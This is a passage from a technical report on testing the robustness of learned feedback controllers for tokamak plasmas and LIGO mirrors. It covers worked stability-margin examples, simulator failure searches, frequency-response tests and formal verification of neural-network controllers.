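Training maximises an average, so it does not search for the worst case either. The same loop shows how this can go wrong. The growth rate and the delay take ten values each, from 200 to 2,000 per second and from 0.04 to 0.40 milliseconds, giving 100 equally likely combinations. A constant disturbance pushes the plasma by 1 millimetre per millisecond, so a stable loop settles at an offset of 1/(g − γ), which is 0.57 millimetres for g = 3,150 and γ = 1,400. The score is 100 minus 20 points for each millimetre of offset, or zero if the plasma is lost.

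| | Gain 3,150 | Gain 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which the plasma is lost | 4 | 0 |
| Average offset where stable (mm) | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Average score | 85.9 | 82.2 |

Training that compared these two gains would choose the higher one, which loses the plasma when the delay is longest and the growth rate is 1,400 or more. Varying one quantity at a time would not reveal this failure, because the higher gain passes at the longest delay with a growth rate of 1,000, and at the fastest growth with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds. Twenty randomly chosen test runs would miss the failing combinations 44% of the time.

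A penalty of more than about 93 points for each lost plasma would reverse the choice, and the penalty would have to be larger if failures were rarer. Degrave's team gave extra weight to the worst component of the score at each moment within an episode. Their reward therefore favours a policy that neglects neither shape nor current, but it does not specially favour one that performs well on the worst plasma in the range. A designer could instead train on the worst 5% of episodes, which in this example would select the lower gain.

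### What a margin leaves out

A classical margin is exact only for a linear model near one operating point, as defenders of learned control can fairly point out. The calculation above leaves out the limit on coil voltage, for instance, so a gain margin of 2.2 does not show how far the plasma can move before it becomes unrecoverable. If full voltage can move the plasma by 7 millimetres per millisecond, no controller can recover a plasma growing at 1,400 per second once it is more than 5 millimetres from mid-height. With a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, the displacement grows by a third before any response arrives, so the largest recoverable displacement is about 3.8 millimetres.

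Voltage and delay also interact. Halving the voltage limit reduces the recoverable displacement to 1.9 millimetres, and doubling the delay reduces it to 2.9 millimetres. A displacement of 1.8 millimetres is therefore recoverable after either change, but not after both, which would reduce the recoverable displacement to 1.4 millimetres. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a planned power plant, where their controller coped with a lower voltage limit or extra delay but lost the plasma with both.

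Even within a linear model, the classical margins consider changes in gain and phase separately. Seiler and his co-authors describe a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerates any gain from 0.2 to 2.1 times its nominal value, yet becomes unstable when gain and phase both change slightly. They recommend the disk margin, which allows both to change at once. They say engineers seldom met this problem when they designed simple controllers by hand, but computer optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile. Neural networks are a very rich class, so adding classical margins to a training reward could have the same effect.

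Conventional controllers also fail on real machines, as in the disruptions on EXL-50U. Kumar and colleagues point out that a conventional position loop can keep the plasma on target while its growth rate becomes dangerously large, because the growth rate does not show up in the position. The small tracking errors published for learned policies do not indicate the growth rate either.

A stability margin is incomplete evidence, which is a reason to test conventional controllers in the same way as learned ones. That does not fill the gap in the evidence for a learned policy. An engineer with a PID loop knows roughly how much extra delay would destabilise it, at least near the operating point, but nobody has published that number for a learned tokamak policy.

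### Measuring something close to a margin

Much of this could be measured with equipment the teams already have. The simplest test is to add a known delay or gain error on the machine. Google injected errors of known size into its quantum processor, and CERN did the same with its radio-frequency settings. No tokamak team described here deliberately added delay to a learned policy's loop. Xing and colleagues left a careful treatment of delay, voltage limits and growth-rate variation for later. They report that engineers on EAST use delay compensation in conventional controllers to widen the range of growth rates they can control.

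On TCV, software could delay each command by one extra cycle of 0.1 milliseconds. The example loop with a gain of 3,150 would remain stable with one extra cycle and become unstable with two. The team could learn this without losing a plasma, because oscillations die away more slowly as a loop approaches instability. Measuring how quickly they fade after a small push, at zero and one extra cycle, would show how much more delay the loop could tolerate.

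A second approach is to linearise the policy at each moment of a shot, by calculating how much each command would change if each measurement changed slightly. Combining the result with a linear model of the plasma would give a margin for that moment. Degrave's team already had a linear plasma model, since they linearised the simulator to calculate their growth rate. With 19 coils, the calculation would have to allow errors in several channels at once, because Seiler and colleagues warn that checking one channel at a time can be too optimistic.

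For the basic EXL-50U policy, the calculation is close to the worked example. The team could plot voltage against height and check whether the slope at mid-height lies well inside the stable range. The plot would also show heights at which the policy pushes too weakly. The loop might still be unstable even if every slope were acceptable, because a gain that varies during the motion can destabilise a delayed loop that would be stable if the gain were fixed at any one of those values.

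Linearisation depends on the model, so an independent check on the machine itself would help. Engineers can add a small oscillation to a command and measure how the loop responds at each frequency. The example loop would start to oscillate near 450 Hz if the delay grew. A 450 Hz signal completes 45 cycles in 100 milliseconds, so the test would fit inside the short windows used on EXL-50U. For a neural network, the team would have to repeat the test at several amplitudes, because the response to a small signal may not predict the response to a large one.

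A live estimate of the growth rate would help operators use these results during a shot. Kumar and colleagues write that EAST has had real-time estimates, though only as advisory signals. Their own controller acts on such estimates directly, but has run only in simulation.

### Searching the simulator for failures

Most random tests cover ordinary conditions. A search program looks for the conditions in which the policy does worst. It simulates a few cases, picks new ones close to those in which the plasma strayed furthest or the oscillations took longest to fade, and repeats. In the 100-combination example, oscillations fade more slowly as delays get longer and growth gets faster, so the search would move towards those conditions even before it found a case in which the plasma was lost.

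If only a few quantities are uncertain, a team could test every combination. Testing ten values for each of the three plasma parameters in the 2022 TCV training would take 1,000 simulations, which the team's computers could run in about five hours. Six quantities would take a million simulations and about six weeks. Beyond that point, a search is the practical choice.

The papers on live tokamak and accelerator runs report tests at chosen or random points, but no search of this kind. The closest is the DIII-D test of four extreme plasma shapes, which varied the targets but not the plasma's own properties. For linear loops, the disk-margin calculation of Seiler and colleagues also constructs the smallest combined change in gain and phase that causes instability. An engineer can insert that change into a fuller simulation as a sensible starting point for the search.

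A search that finds no failures proves little, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them. A failure it does find may exist only in the simulator.

### A learned controller judged by frequency

Among learned controllers on large physics instruments, one trained for LIGO has come closest to this kind of assessment. LIGO's detectors sense gravitational waves by comparing laser light in two 4-kilometre arms. Light pressure makes one tilting motion of the mirrors unstable, so a feedback loop has to hold them steady. Strong feedback resists ground vibration but adds noise that hides astronomical signals between 10 and 30 Hz. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the TCV studies, trained a policy for this loop in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*.

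The reward filters the simulated signals into frequency bands. It scores the slow pointing error in one band and how much the controller acts in the bands where it should stay quiet. It then multiplies the scores, so a policy has to do well on all of them. Each training episode drew a new frequency for the unstable motion, within 20% of its nominal value, and a new level of ground noise.

The policy then controlled the loop alone at the Livingston observatory for well over an hour in total, across several sessions. In December 2024 it reduced the control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of about 32. Its pointing error was about 80 nanoradians, three times that of the existing controller but within the limit of 250. The measured spectra matched the simulation above 0.1 Hz.

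These spectra are better evidence than an average tracking error, because a loop close to instability usually shows a peak near the frequency at which it would start to oscillate. But they don't show how far the loop is from instability. The existing linear controller has a phase margin of 15 to 20 degrees and a gain margin of a factor of two. Buchli and colleagues give no such figures for the policy, and write that they lack "theoretical mathematical predictors for robustness".

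A margin would also be harder to define for the policy, whose response is clearly nonlinear above about 2.5 Hz. The linear loop's margins depend on its behaviour at several frequencies between 1 and 3 Hz. If the same frequencies matter for the policy, a margin measured with a small disturbance might not hold for a larger one.

Before running the policy live, the team tested it in simulation with ground noise up to ten times nominal, twice the highest level in training. They also added sudden pushes, bursts modelled on real glitches, and delays of up to 50 control steps. This is the most systematic set of robustness tests reported before any of the live runs discussed here. But the tests varied the unstable frequency over the same 20% range used in training, and the paper gives no pass criteria. It shows the response to only one burst, which the policy handled much more gently than an optimised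 linear controller.

The linear controllers in the simulated comparison had to meet two stability requirements that the policy did not have to meet. They needed a disk margin of at least one half, which implies a phase margin of at least about 28 degrees, more than the existing controller has. They also had to remain provably stable when the unstable frequency shifted by 20%. Some of the policy's advantage may therefore come from the freedom to run with less margin. A second stabilising controller helped the linear designs, but their stability condition was stricter than necessary. Buchli and colleagues judged these designs unfit for the real observatory because they reacted too aggressively. Testing linear controllers designed without the margin requirement would show how much of the advantage it explains.

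### What a proof would add

Formal verification would replace tests with a mathematical proof that a policy keeps the plasma or beam stable in every case in a stated set, including untested ones. Such proofs exist for small problems. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) alternate between a training step that raises the reward and a correction step that moves the network to the nearest one with a provable disk margin. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a flexible rod attached to a cart. The proof covers a linear model plus errors of bounded size, so it would apply to a real machine only if someone showed that the machine stays within those bounds. The method can also reject a stable controller because it fails to find a proof. The basic EXL-50U policy would be a good first candidate, since it has one input and one output and the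 team already has linear models of the plasma, but its 1,024 hidden units would make the calculation large. For quantum feedback, Guatto's team notes that analytical robustness results exist only in particular cases. None of the live deployments described in this report came with a formal proof of stability.
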